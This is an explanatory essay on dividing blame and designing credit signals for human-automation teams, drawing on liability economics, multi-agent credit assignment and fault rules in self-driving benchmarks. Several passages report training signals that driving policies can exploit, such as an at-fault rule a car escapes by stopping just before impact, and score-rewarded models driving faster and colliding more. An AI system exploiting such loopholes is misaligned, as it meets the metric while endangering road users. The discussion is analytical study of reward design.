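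Replaying a run from a saved state can mislead even when repeated replays agree. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 intermediate states of a software task and restarted copies of each. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and for 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the current position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. The differences never changed the final grade, and the test used no language model, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an earlier step should run the counterfactual and report how closely the replay matches the original.

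Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what would have happened if only one party had failed, and calculating agent-specific effects requires knowing how the driver would have responded to a different car. Nobody can test either directly by restoring the driver to an earlier state. The best evidence is usually how other drivers behave, which can narrow the plausible answers but cannot settle what this driver would have done.

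Suppose a trial finds that 30% of distracted drivers brake in time with a lenient alert and 60% with a strict one. A driver with the lenient alert then crashes, and we want to know the chance that the strict alert would have saved him. Out of 100 distracted drivers, 70 crash with the lenient alert. If the strict alert never makes anyone worse off, it saves 30 of those 70, so the chance is 43%. But perhaps it startles the 30 drivers who would otherwise have braked, causing them to crash, and saves 60 of the other 70. Then the chance is 86%. The trial results are consistent with any chance from 43% to 86%.

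*Agent-Specific Effects* gets a single answer by adding an assumption called noise monotonicity, which gives 43% in this example. When Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately used wrong versions of the assumption in one of their tests, some of the errors were large. The range from 43% to 86% includes 50%, the usual threshold in civil cases, so a court could not tell from this trial whether the strict alert would probably have saved the driver. In their later paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest working with such ranges when the assumption is doubtful, although the shares may then no longer add up to the whole.

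## Why a fair share of blame can be a poor incentive

Suppose a court knew exactly what the driver and the car would have done in every alternative scenario, and used this knowledge to divide the harm from a crash fairly. The shares would add up to 100% and determine how much each party pays. But a party deciding how to act next time needs to know how much better things would have gone if it had acted differently. Dana's motorway crash would not have happened without both failures, so Dana and the carmaker could each have prevented 100% of the harm, which adds up to 200%.

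### Half the loss, half the incentive

The difference matters when care costs something. Suppose that a crash costs 100 and happens only if the software and Dana both fail. Each time the car approaches a stopped van, the software fails 10% of the time and Dana fails half the time, independently of each other. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 per encounter. The carmaker could cut the software's failure rate to 5% at a cost of 2 per encounter, which would reduce the expected loss to 2.5. Society would save 2.5 by spending 2, so the carmaker should do it. Whether it will depends on how much of the loss it bears:

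| Carmaker's share of each loss | Expected payment, old software | Expected payment, new software | Saving | Worth spending 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 | No |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | No |
| 100% | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Yes |

An even split is hard to fault on fairness, and it matches the Shapley value. But it leaves the old software on the road, because whoever improves the software gets only half of the benefit.

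If only the carmaker could improve, a court could fix this by making it bear at least 80% of every loss. But if Dana could also cut her failure rate from 50% to 45%, with an effort worth 0.2 per encounter, both would need a large share of the loss. With the new software in place, her effort would save 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.25 per encounter, so she should make it, but she will do so only if she bears at least 80% of the loss. Her greater attention would reduce the new software's savings to 2.25, so the carmaker would now need to bear at least 89%. The two shares add up to about 169%, so the court cannot get both improvements by dividing the loss between them.

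### Holmström's theorem

The economist Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that this problem is general. (Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when others bear part of the cost.) His theorem is about teams that share what they produce, and Border (2004), in lecture notes also called *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out what it assumes:

- Two or more people each choose how much effort to make, and nobody can observe anyone else's effort.
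- The team's output rises smoothly with each person's effort, without increasing returns, and luck plays no part.
- Each person cares only about money received minus the cost of their own effort, and the last bit of effort never costs less than the one before.
- Pay depends only on total output, and everyone's pay always adds up to exactly that output. Economists call this budget balance.
- Some combination of efforts makes output minus the total cost of effort as large as possible, and it requires everyone to do something.

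Under these assumptions, no rule for sharing the output makes the best combination of efforts an equilibrium. At least one person will always gain by doing a little less, even if all the others do their part.

The reasoning is short when pay varies smoothly with output. Let $x$ be output, $a_i$ person i's effort, $v_i$ the cost of that effort and $s_i(x)$ the person's pay. The efforts are best for the team when

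$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i),$$

but each person stops where

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

Both equations hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so each person must keep the whole of the last pound the team earns. This is impossible with two or more people, because their shares of that pound add up to one pound.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because it ignores pay rules with sudden jumps. The full proof covers them too. If output falls slightly, nobody can tell who slacked, so each person's pay has to fall by enough to deter that person from slacking. In a team of n people, the total cut would have to be about n times the lost output, but budget balance limits the cut to the lost output.

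Luck plays a part in crashes, which breaks one of the assumptions. But the short argument still works if there are only two outcomes, a crash costing 100 or no crash, and each party can adjust its care smoothly. Each party would have to be 100 worse off after a crash, yet their losses would have to total only 100.

The solution is to give up budget balance. A team could pay each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the best level, and nothing if it falls short. Anyone who slacks then loses a whole bonus, and nobody in the team gets the forfeited money. Holmström saw running such schemes as a new role for an owner or manager. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that after a bad result, all the members would prefer to cancel the contract and share the output. An outsider entitled to the forfeited money would stop them, but would also profit from the team's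 failure.

Rasmusen also shows that the theorem can fail when people dislike risk. In what he calls a "massacre" contract, low output triggers a lottery in which one random member receives everything and all the others pay a penalty. The budget balances, and if the members fear the lottery enough, nobody slacks and it never takes place. But it would be a grossly unfair way to assign blame, since the person who slacked might win.

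### How negligence law gets round the problem

In Holmström's teams, pay can depend only on the result. A court deciding a negligence case also considers how careful each party was, which can give both parties the right incentive even though the damages never exceed the harm. Brown first proved this in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973), according to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

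In the simplest version of Shavell's account, an injurer spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x). The best level of care, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h, and the court sets the legal standard at that level. An injurer who takes less care pays for the whole harm, while one who takes x* pays no damages, so x* is the injurer's cheapest choice. If the victim can also take care, the victim gains the full benefit of preventing any remaining harm, because the injurer meets the standard and the victim bears that harm. Each of them therefore acts as if the entire loss were theirs, although only one of them bears it.

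In this model, the rule also works if the court divides the damages when both parties were negligent. Suppose the court finds both the old software and Dana's inattention negligent, and splits the loss evenly between her and the carmaker. With the old software, the carmaker expects to pay half of 5, or 2.5. With the new software, it meets the standard and pays no damages. Spending 2 on the improvement saves it 2.5, so it makes the improvement. If the court split the loss evenly regardless of care, the improvement would save the carmaker only 1.25.

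However, a lower percentage weakens the carmaker's incentive. At 33%, the share that the Benavides jury gave Tesla, meeting the standard would save it 1.65, less than 2. Brown's result still holds because drivers take due care in the equilibrium. If Dana always took due care, a negligent carmaker would be the only negligent party and would pay for everything. But one reason courts find negligence at all, according to Shavell, is that people cannot control their behaviour perfectly at every moment. With partial driving automation, nearly every crash of this kind follows a lapse by the driver, and a jury can count that lapse as negligence. The carmaker then rarely pays more than its percentage, unless the law makes it cover the share of a driver who cannot pay.

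To set a negligence standard, a judge or jury also has to know how each party's care changes the probability of an accident. If a court decides that the old software was acceptable because nobody sold anything better that year, the carmaker saves nothing by improving it. If courts make unpredictable mistakes, companies may take too much care because they fear being wrongly held liable. Once a company has met the standard, it doesn't pay for the harm its cars still cause, so it has too little reason to limit how much they drive or to research something better than the standard requires.

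Other economists doubt that the model describes real cases well. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, consider accidents that either party could prevent, when neither knows what care costs the other and so can't predict whom a court will hold liable. Care by either party then reduces the prospect of liability for both, so both take too little care. Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, argues that negligence rules give both parties efficient incentives only under unrealistic conditions. He would divide liability according to how much each party's actions raised the probability of the accident, a measure closer to what a party needs to know when deciding how to act.

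### Paying damages to the state

A legal system could also break budget balance openly. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) imagines roads on which every car is driverless and every accident involves two cars. If A and B each lose $25,000 in a collision and must compensate each other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000. Both end up $25,000 worse off, just as they would without liability. Making the manufacturers pay instead changes little, because they pass the cost on to their customers.

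Shavell proposes that each side pay its damages to the state. A and B then each bear their own loss of $25,000 and pay another $25,000, so the accident costs each of them the full $50,000. Together they bear $100,000 for a harm of $50,000, which is an unfair way to divide the loss but gives them the right incentive to buy safer cars and drive fewer miles.

Victims would get nothing from whoever injured them, but they could buy insurance. One reason to prefer insurance, from Shavell's earlier article, is that the legal system spends on average a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. A harder problem is how the state would learn of minor accidents, since both sides would save money by not reporting them. The proposal also assumes that nobody is driving, so it does not directly apply to Dana. But it does show that compensating victims and discouraging accidents are separate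 tasks, and that one payment from injurer to victim may do only the first well.

### Penalties that nobody pays

No money changes hands when a program is penalised in training, so the penalties for a crash need not add up to the harm. An engineer training two programs can avoid Holmström's problem by penalising each by the full 100 for the same crash.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), a NASA survey, drew this contrast with law early on. Regulators have to add incentives to what people already want, while the designer of artificial agents decides everything the agents pursue. Wolpert and Tumer treat money as a special case, in which one agent's account must go down when another's goes up. This constraint improves the overall result for some goals and worsens it for others, and a designer can drop it.

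The size of the penalty still matters, because the program weighs it against other things. Suppose halving the software's failure rate makes driving slower and jerkier, which the engineers count as a loss of 2 per encounter. With a crash penalty of 50, which is the harm minus Dana's fair share, the program gains only 1.25 by improving, less than the loss of 2, so it will not improve. With a penalty of 300, it gains 7.5 and would accept far too much braking for plastic bags. The right penalty is 100, the whole harm, however much of the blame Dana deserves.

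Basing every agent's reward on the whole team's result again makes it hard to tell whose actions earned it. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio that gets worse as the team grows.

### Difference rewards

Their remedy is to subtract what would have happened anyway. An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result if that agent had taken some default action while all the others acted as they did:

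$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here G is the team's result, $a_i$ is what agent i did, $a_{-i}$ is what everyone else did, and $c_i$ is the default action. The second term does not depend on what the agent actually did, so anything that raises the agent's difference reward also raises the team's result.

Suppose that the result is −100 for a crash and 0 otherwise, ignoring the small cost of braking, and that the default action is to brake hard. In each of these encounters the software does not brake:

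| Encounter | Actual result | Result with hard braking | Difference reward | Half of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van is in clear view and Dana is looking away | −100 | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| The van slides into the lane too late for any braking to help | −100 | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| The van is in clear view and Dana brakes in time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An even split penalises the software equally for the crash it could have prevented and the crash it could not. The difference reward applies the whole penalty to the crash that better braking would have prevented. It gives no penalty for the failure that Dana caught, but the penalties are still correct on average. If Dana fails half the time, each avoidable failure by the software gets an average penalty of 50, which is the expected harm from that failure with her at the wheel.

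These rewards can greatly speed up learning. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, from 1999, tested them on the bar problem, in which simulated agents choose which nights to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. In one version, agents rewarded with the whole team's result took 1,250 simulated weeks to reach the best pattern of attendance, five times as long as agents with a difference-type reward.

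Difference rewards share a weakness with the but-for test. In the wet-road crash, either failure alone was enough to cause the crash, so the software's difference reward is 0, and Dana's would be too. Two programs in this position could keep failing together because neither gets a signal to change. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that agents following such rewards may settle where no agent can improve the result alone, although several could improve it together. In practice, though, programs try random actions during training, and as soon as one happens to brake, the other's failure becomes decisive and gets the full penalty.

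### What the default action changes

The choice of default looks as if it should matter enormously. Return to the crash in which Dana is looking away from a van in clear view, and suppose that gentle braking would have made the collision milder, with a harm of 40. The software's difference reward for each thing it might have done depends on the default:

| Default action | Reward for not braking | Reward for braking gently | Reward for braking hard |
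|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | −100 | −40 | 0 |
| Brake gently | −60 | 0 | +40 |
| Do not brake | 0 | +60 | +100 |

If these numbers were read as degrees of responsibility, the software's responsibility for failing to brake would be 100, 60 or zero, depending on the row. A learner would learn the same thing from every row, because braking hard always scores 100 more than not braking. Tumer and Wolpert state the general result that a difference reward stays aligned with the team's goal whatever fixed default the designer picks. A court, however, would base its verdict on the number itself, so choosing the default would amount to choosing the standard of care.

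The default still affects how fast and how reliably a program learns. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, note that a good one is often hard to choose, and that difference rewards usually need a simulator to work out what the default would have led to. Their method, COMA, avoids both by comparing an action with the average of what the agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each thing. A second neural network, the critic, estimates the value Q of every combination of actions, and developers need it only during training. The signal for agent i is

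$$A_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i')\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a_i'))$$

where s is the situation and $\pi_i(a_i')$ is the probability that the agent would have taken action $a_i'$. The sum is called a counterfactual baseline.

Suppose the car's program brakes hard for 90% of such vans and does not brake for the rest. With Dana looking away, the baseline is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10. After subtracting the baseline, not braking scores −100 − (−10) = −90 and braking scores 0 − (−10) = +10. When braking could not have helped, both actions score 0. The scores average to zero when weighted by how often the program takes each action, so subtracting the baseline does not push the training in a wrong direction.

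A program that brakes for only 1% of vans has a baseline of −99, so it scores −1 for causing a crash and +99 for avoiding one. This is a good training signal, since braking still scores 100 points more than crashing. But it is an absurd measure of blame, because the less often a program brakes, the smaller its penalty for each crash.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game *StarCraft*, where it did significantly better on average than other methods of the same type. COMA was an influential early method, but it suits agents that choose from a short list of actions. A steering angle can take any value, and a critic poorly estimates the results of an angle that the program has rarely tried.

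*Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) therefore draws the default action at random from the agent's own past actions. In a simulation with three cooperating cars and two oncoming ones, cars trained this way had a collision rate of 0.067, compared with 0.76 or more for five older methods. Most of that gap may not be due to credit assignment, since the older methods designed for short lists of actions could choose among only five manoeuvres, such as changing lane or slowing down. In a fairer comparison that kept continuous steering and changed only the default, fixing it at "steer straight ahead" gave worse results than drawing it from past actions, so a default that is harmless in theory can still be a poor choice in practice. Huang ran each experiment only three times.

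### Credit in teams that take turns

COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed. This makes sense when all the agents act at once, but when they take turns it ignores how one agent's action affects the next. Suppose one program writes a plan and another writes code from it, and the code works 60% of the time with a good plan and 30% with a bad one. In one run, the plan is bad and the code fails. If we change the plan but keep the same faulty code, it still fails, so the planner gets no penalty, even though a good plan would probably have led to different code.

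*COSAC* lets the later agents respond. An agent's credit is how much its action raises or lowers the team's expected reward, given everything that came before it. If the planner writes good plans half the time, the expected reward before it acts is 0.45, so a good plan gets a credit of 0.15 and a bad one gets −0.15, whatever happened later in that run.

The method estimates these credits in three steps. First, it runs the team repeatedly and records each agent's actions and the shared reward. Second, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the reward as a sum of separate contributions from the agents' actions. Third, for each agent, it has the later agents continue from the action that agent took and from alternatives, and uses the model to predict the reward in each case. The third step needs more computation but no more runs in the real environment or evaluations of the result.

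In the main comparison, the rival method gives every agent the same shared reward. These figures show how far each method's reward fell short of the best possible over the course of training, so lower is better:

| Test | Shared reward | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple choice game, 2 agents | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| Simple choice game, 10 agents | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Game in which only the combination of two choices matters | 0.104 | 0.084 |
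| Four language models answering science questions, rewarded for agreeing on the right answer | 0.337 | 0.279 |
| Four language models writing Python programs | 0.133 | 0.052 |

The gains are mostly in larger teams, as expected from the argument about noise. With two agents, as in Dana's car, the plain shared reward did slightly better. One partner adds little noise, and estimating separate credits introduces its own errors.

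A crash that needs two failures also fits poorly with the assumption that each agent's action contributes separately, because missing the van does harm only if Dana misses it too. In the game where only the combination of actions mattered, COSAC with separate contributions had a shortfall of 0.144, which was worse than the shared reward's. The shortfall fell to 0.084 only after the researchers added a term for every pair of actions, and the number of terms grows quickly with the size of the team.

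The programming result looks the most impressive but is the least certain. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser shared a reward equal to the fraction of tests that the final program passed. COSAC cut the shortfall by 61% across ten tasks, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward, and without it the cut was 24%. COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and tied on two. The overall difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.051), and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods ended at the same final reward. COSAC mainly helped the team learn faster. On the science questions, it also gave a higher final reward when the models had to agree, but not when each earned points for its own answer.

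All the agents in these tests were machines, so COSAC could rerun the later ones after a different action as often as necessary. If the later agent is a human driver, the engineers have to replace her with a model of how drivers behave, and the car's credit will be only as accurate as that model.

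## Fault rules in the training of driving systems

A difference reward requires an estimate of what would have happened if the car had acted otherwise. Many researchers who train driving software use a simpler substitute, an at-fault rule, which determines from the geometry of a collision whether the automated car caused it. Such rules began in benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Developers now also use benchmark scores as rewards in training, so rules written to rank systems also serve as corrective signals.

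### The nuPlan rule, case by case

An influential version comes from nuPlan, a driving simulator built on recorded traffic. The documentation, Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, uses "at-fault" for collisions that the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, should have prevented. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, adapt the rule for a benchmark called BehaviorBench and give it exact thresholds:

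| Collision | How the rule recognises it | Is the automated car at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The automated car is stopped | It is moving at less than 0.1 metres per second | No |
| The other party is stationary | Same threshold | Yes |
| Front contact | The other vehicle is within a 60-degree cone ahead, and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 metres per second | Yes |
| Rear contact | The other vehicle is in a 30-degree sector behind | Only if it was changing lanes |
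| Side contact | Any remaining angle | Only if it was changing lanes |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | Any contact | Always |

The car counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and has drifted sideways by more than 0.3 metres. Motional's original is more lenient in some ways. It does not automatically put the car at fault for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and it allows one at-fault collision with an object such as a traffic cone.

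Under this rule, Dana's car is at fault because it hit a stationary van. The rule doesn't consider the human supervisor, so nothing Dana did or failed to do affects the result. Uber's test car is at fault for hitting Elaine Herzberg, even though she was jaywalking. The taxi that brakes for a plastic bag is not at fault when the car behind runs into it. A car that stops in the middle of a junction just before a lorry hits it is also not at fault. This loophole is much like handing back control just before impact.

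Neither BehaviorBench nor nuPlan would count the dragging in the Cruise case. BehaviorBench ends a scenario at the first collision, and nuPlan ignores a road user once the car has hit them, so software trained only on these scores would never learn what to do after hitting someone.

The exemptions partly make up for a weakness of the simulators. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a related benchmark in which the other road users replay their recorded movements and cannot react. If the automated car drives more slowly than the person who made the recording, the replayed car behind will run into it, and penalising the software for that would be pointless. Pedestrians and cyclists in BehaviorBench also replay recordings, but the rule for them, read literally, blames a stationary car when a replayed cyclist rides into it.

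Whether a simulated car is judged at fault also depends on how the simulator moves the other traffic. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, made a simulated car follow the recorded path of a human driver. The same path scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions when the other cars followed their recordings, and 85.6 when a simple program drove them. A real driver would have responded to the changed traffic, so the lower score does not mean that the recorded drivers drove badly.

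### How one collision makes a drive worthless

BehaviorBench combines the fault verdict with other measures in a single score for each scenario:

$$\text{score} = (1-F)(1-R)\,G\,(0.2\,C + 0.5\,A + 0.3\,M)$$

F is 1 if the car had an at-fault collision, R is 1 if it left the road, and G is 1 if it reached its goal; otherwise each is 0. The remaining terms run from 0 to 1 and measure comfort (C), alignment with the lane (A) and closeness to the middle of the lane (M). A successful drive with C = 0.9, A = 0.8 and M = 0.7 scores 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.21 = 0.79, but one at-fault collision would reduce this to zero.

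A blameless collision should have the same effect here, because it ends the scenario before the car reaches its goal. The exemptions matter more in NAVSIM, whose score has no goal term:

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12}$$

N is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it has one with a static object, and 0 if it has any other at-fault collision. D is 1 if the car stayed on drivable ground, T is 1 if it kept clear of near-collisions, C is comfort, and P is progress along the route. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks for D, T and C scores 0.92, even if another car hits it from behind. Hitting a traffic cone halves the score to 0.46, and hitting a car or a person reduces it to 0.

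Neither formula accounts for how hard the impact was. In San Antonio, slowing from about 74 mph to 39 mph would probably have saved the Honda's driver, but it would not have raised the Ford's score.

### Policies trained on the score

Several recent systems learn from these scores directly. *FocusDrive* (2026) fine-tunes a model that turns images and text into a path for the car. The model proposes several paths for each scene, each path's NAVSIM score is used as its reward, and training makes the paths with above-average scores more likely. This raised the model's average score from 88.9 to 91.1 out of 100, and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 98.7 to 99.3. *NoRD* (2026) also uses the NAVSIM score as a reward.

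The fault rule can shape training without being a reward. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from the path a human driver took and generate thousands of variations on it. The planner can be trained to copy a variation only if that variation gets full marks for avoiding at-fault collisions and passes several other checks. A second part of the system learns to predict the fault verdict and the other components of the score, and uses its predictions to choose the car's path from 64 candidates.

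Training on the whole score can also backfire. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several ways of training the same starting model, using a newer version of the NAVSIM score and a set of difficult scenes. In these results from real scenes, 1 is the best possible value:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
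| Rewarded with the whole score | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Safety rules as soft constraints | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Soft constraints, with an older learning algorithm | 0.986 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

Rewarding the model with the whole score made it faster and more likely to cause a collision. The paper attributes this to the score dropping to zero after any violation, which gives the model too little guidance. If every path the model proposes for a scene ends in an at-fault collision, a path that nearly avoids the crash scores zero, the same as one that never brakes. Training with soft constraints instead gives each safety rule its own penalty, which rises while the model breaks that rule in more than 1% of cases.

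*FocusDrive* improved with a similar all-or-nothing reward, but it started from a model that rarely caused collisions and was tested on easier scenes. This kind of reward may work well for refining a model that already drives well but badly for improving one that often fails.

### Penalising every collision

Other researchers leave fault out of the reward. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, let one program drive up to 64 cars in the same scene. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal, and each car in a collision loses 0.75, whoever caused it. In 10,000 scenes that the program had not trained on, 99.8% of cars reached their goals and 0.44% collided.

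*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) likewise rewards progress if there is no collision and gives −1 if there is one. Distelzweig and colleagues judge planners by the at-fault rule but train their own with a penalty for every collision. In the versions with adjustable driving styles, that penalty grows with the car's speed. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) also penalise risk before any collision. Their training cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, for the car and for other road users, so a milder crash counts as an improvement.

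Penalizing only at-fault collisions can favour different actions from penalizing every collision. Suppose a lorry is approaching the automated car too fast from behind. Moving into the next lane would cut the chance of a crash from 10% to 2% but lose 1 point for the delay. If every collision carries a 100-point penalty, moving over saves 8 points on average and is clearly worthwhile. If only at-fault collisions count, it saves nothing, because a car that stays in its lane isn't at fault under the rule. Moving over could even incur the penalty, because under BehaviorBench's rule the car is at fault if the lorry hits it while it is changing lanes.

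A blanket penalty has the opposite weakness, because it can make staying parked the best policy. Suppose a car gets 1 point for completing a trip, nothing for staying parked, and a penalty of K for a collision, which also ends the trip. If p is the chance of a collision, driving is worthwhile only if (1 − p) − pK > 0, so p must be below 1/(1 + K). With K = 100, the limit is about 1%. If other people's mistakes cause a collision on 2% of trips whatever the car does, the best policy is never to leave. *CorrectionPlanner* describes a milder form of this problem, in which a planner moves very slowly to avoid collisions.

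The penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues chose is too small to cause this. Their cars can keep driving after a collision, so a car that hits another and still reaches its goal ends up 0.25 points ahead, ignoring any discount for delay. So their program's success is weak evidence of how a car would behave under a penalty that reflected the real harm of a crash.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same planner twice, once with an at-fault rule and once with a blanket penalty, and compared the results. The closest evidence is indirect:

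- Jaeger and colleagues trained a planner in CARLA, a simulator that counts being hit from behind as the planner's fault. One of its two main failures was being hit by cars that ran red lights. In the example they show, it tries to escape into the opposite lane but accelerates too slowly. An at-fault rule would have given it no reason to try.
- Distelzweig and colleagues compared an aggressive, a normal and a cautious style of driving. The aggressive style crashed most, but the cautious one crashed slightly more than the normal one, perhaps because hesitating in dense traffic provokes collisions. This suggests that timid driving isn't always safer. It doesn't test the penalty, which had the same weight in the normal and cautious styles.
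- In the comparison of soft constraints, the model with the fewest at-fault collisions also made the least progress. Timidity can therefore appear under an at-fault rule too.

Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner trained with copies of itself almost never caused a collision with them, but its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high with cars that followed a simple rule-based program. That rate did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps of training. The planner had learned to rely on how its copies respond. A blanket penalty therefore teaches a car to guard against other drivers' mistakes only if the training includes drivers who make such mistakes.

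### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The nuPlan rule considers mainly the moment of contact. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a rule based on what each driver did beforehand. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, and set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its central idea is that a car must always keep enough distance to stop safely in the worst case that it can reasonably expect. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

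$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$. The rear car may still be accelerating at a until its response time is over, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

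Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 30 + 1 = 31 metres before it brakes and 32²/8 = 128 metres while braking. The front car needs 30²/16, or about 56 metres, to stop. The safe distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres. If the vehicle ahead is a stationary van, its stopping distance is zero and the safe distance is 159 metres, or about 520 feet, which is less than the 1,300 feet from which the Honda in San Antonio was in clear view.

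Once the distance becomes unsafe, RSS specifies a proper response, here braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder after the response time. A driver who fails to do this is responsible for the crash that follows. If all drivers follow the rules and the assumptions about braking hold, no collisions can occur in the model. RSS also covers dangerous cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked.

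Unlike the nuPlan rule, RSS requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if the car can do so without causing another one. For example, a car would have to change lanes if a lorry was approaching too fast from behind and the next lane was free. This makes RSS closer to negligence law, and to a sensible training signal, than a rule that excuses the car as soon as another driver has made a mistake.

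The formula's results depend heavily on the values used. If $b_{\min}$ in the example is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 103 metres to 60. Other drivers are more likely to cut into the larger gap, but the smaller one is dangerous if the brakes or the road are worse than expected. In 2019, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out that slopes, bends and slippery surfaces change how hard a car can brake, so a fixed set of values can fail in ordinary conditions. The choice of values also determines who is to blame, and a company that sells the technology has an interest in that choice.

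A more basic limitation is that the formula assumes the other car's position and speed are known. Uber's software detected Herzberg in time but could not predict her path, and the Ford in San Antonio did not recognise the Honda as an obstacle. A distance rule can't help when the system doesn't recognise an obstacle. RSS also allows the front car to brake as hard as $b_{\max}$ at any time, so the taxi that brakes for a plastic bag is still not held responsible.

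### Learning from human takeovers

When a person supervises the car, engineers can learn from mistakes that don't lead to crashes. If Dana sees the van and brakes, she takes over because she thinks the software is about to go wrong. Crash investigators would never hear of the incident, but the car can record it and the developer can train the software on it. However, the takeover marks only when Dana acted, and the software may have made its mistake several seconds earlier.

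The simplest methods train the software to copy what the human did after taking over. HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, works this way. The software learns how to get out of trouble, but not which of its own decisions led there.

*RLIF* (2023), by Jianlan Luo and colleagues, uses human takeovers as a penalty. The software gets −1 when the human steps in and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier decisions, and the discount factor determines how far back it reaches. At ten decisions a second, a factor of 0.9 leaves a decision three seconds before the takeover with only about 4% of the penalty, while a factor of 0.99 leaves it with 74%. The engineer who picks the factor therefore decides how far back to assign blame, usually without knowing when the mistake happened. In tests on simulated control tasks and real robots, RLIF did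 better than methods that copy the human, especially when the human was not an expert.

A more recent method applies the correction forwards. Haoyuan Cai, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou (2025) describe it in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*:

1. While the software drives, a prediction model works out where the car will go if it continues as planned, and shows this path to the human.
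2. If the human doesn't like the path, they take over and do something else.
3. The method assumes that the human would have made the same correction at each of the next L steps along the predicted path. For each step, it records that the human's action was better than the software's.
4. Training makes the software more likely to copy the human, and more likely to choose the better action at each of the predicted steps.

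One takeover provides lessons about dangerous positions that the car never reached. In tests on simulated driving and robot manipulation, the software learned faster and needed fewer human demonstrations than with earlier methods.

Choosing L involves a trade-off, which Cai and colleagues also analyse mathematically. If L is too small, the software learns little about the danger ahead, but if it is too large, the assumption in the third step becomes false. If Dana steers left to get round the van, steering left is probably still correct half a second later, but after three seconds it would take the car off the road. Braking for the van stays correct for longer, so the best L depends on the kind of mistake.

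All these methods depend on when the human acts. If Dana brakes two seconds late, a penalty that fades with time falls mainly on the software's last decisions, and even less of it reaches the original mistake. Some methods also treat the absence of a takeover as approval. Jonathan Spencer and colleagues proposed this in 2020, reasonably arguing that a supervisor who doesn't step in is probably satisfied. With partial driving automation, the supervisor may just be looking at a screen. The San Antonio driver did not correct the car during the 12 seconds the Honda was in view, and a method that treated his inaction as approval would have marked driving towards a stationary car as acceptable. Overreliance therefore worsens the training data as well as the supervision.

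Needless takeovers cause a different error. If nervous drivers often brake when the car has the situation under control, the software learns to brake earlier than it needs to, much as it might under a large blanket penalty. The penalty in *RLIF* is informative only if people are more likely to step in when the software's action is worse.

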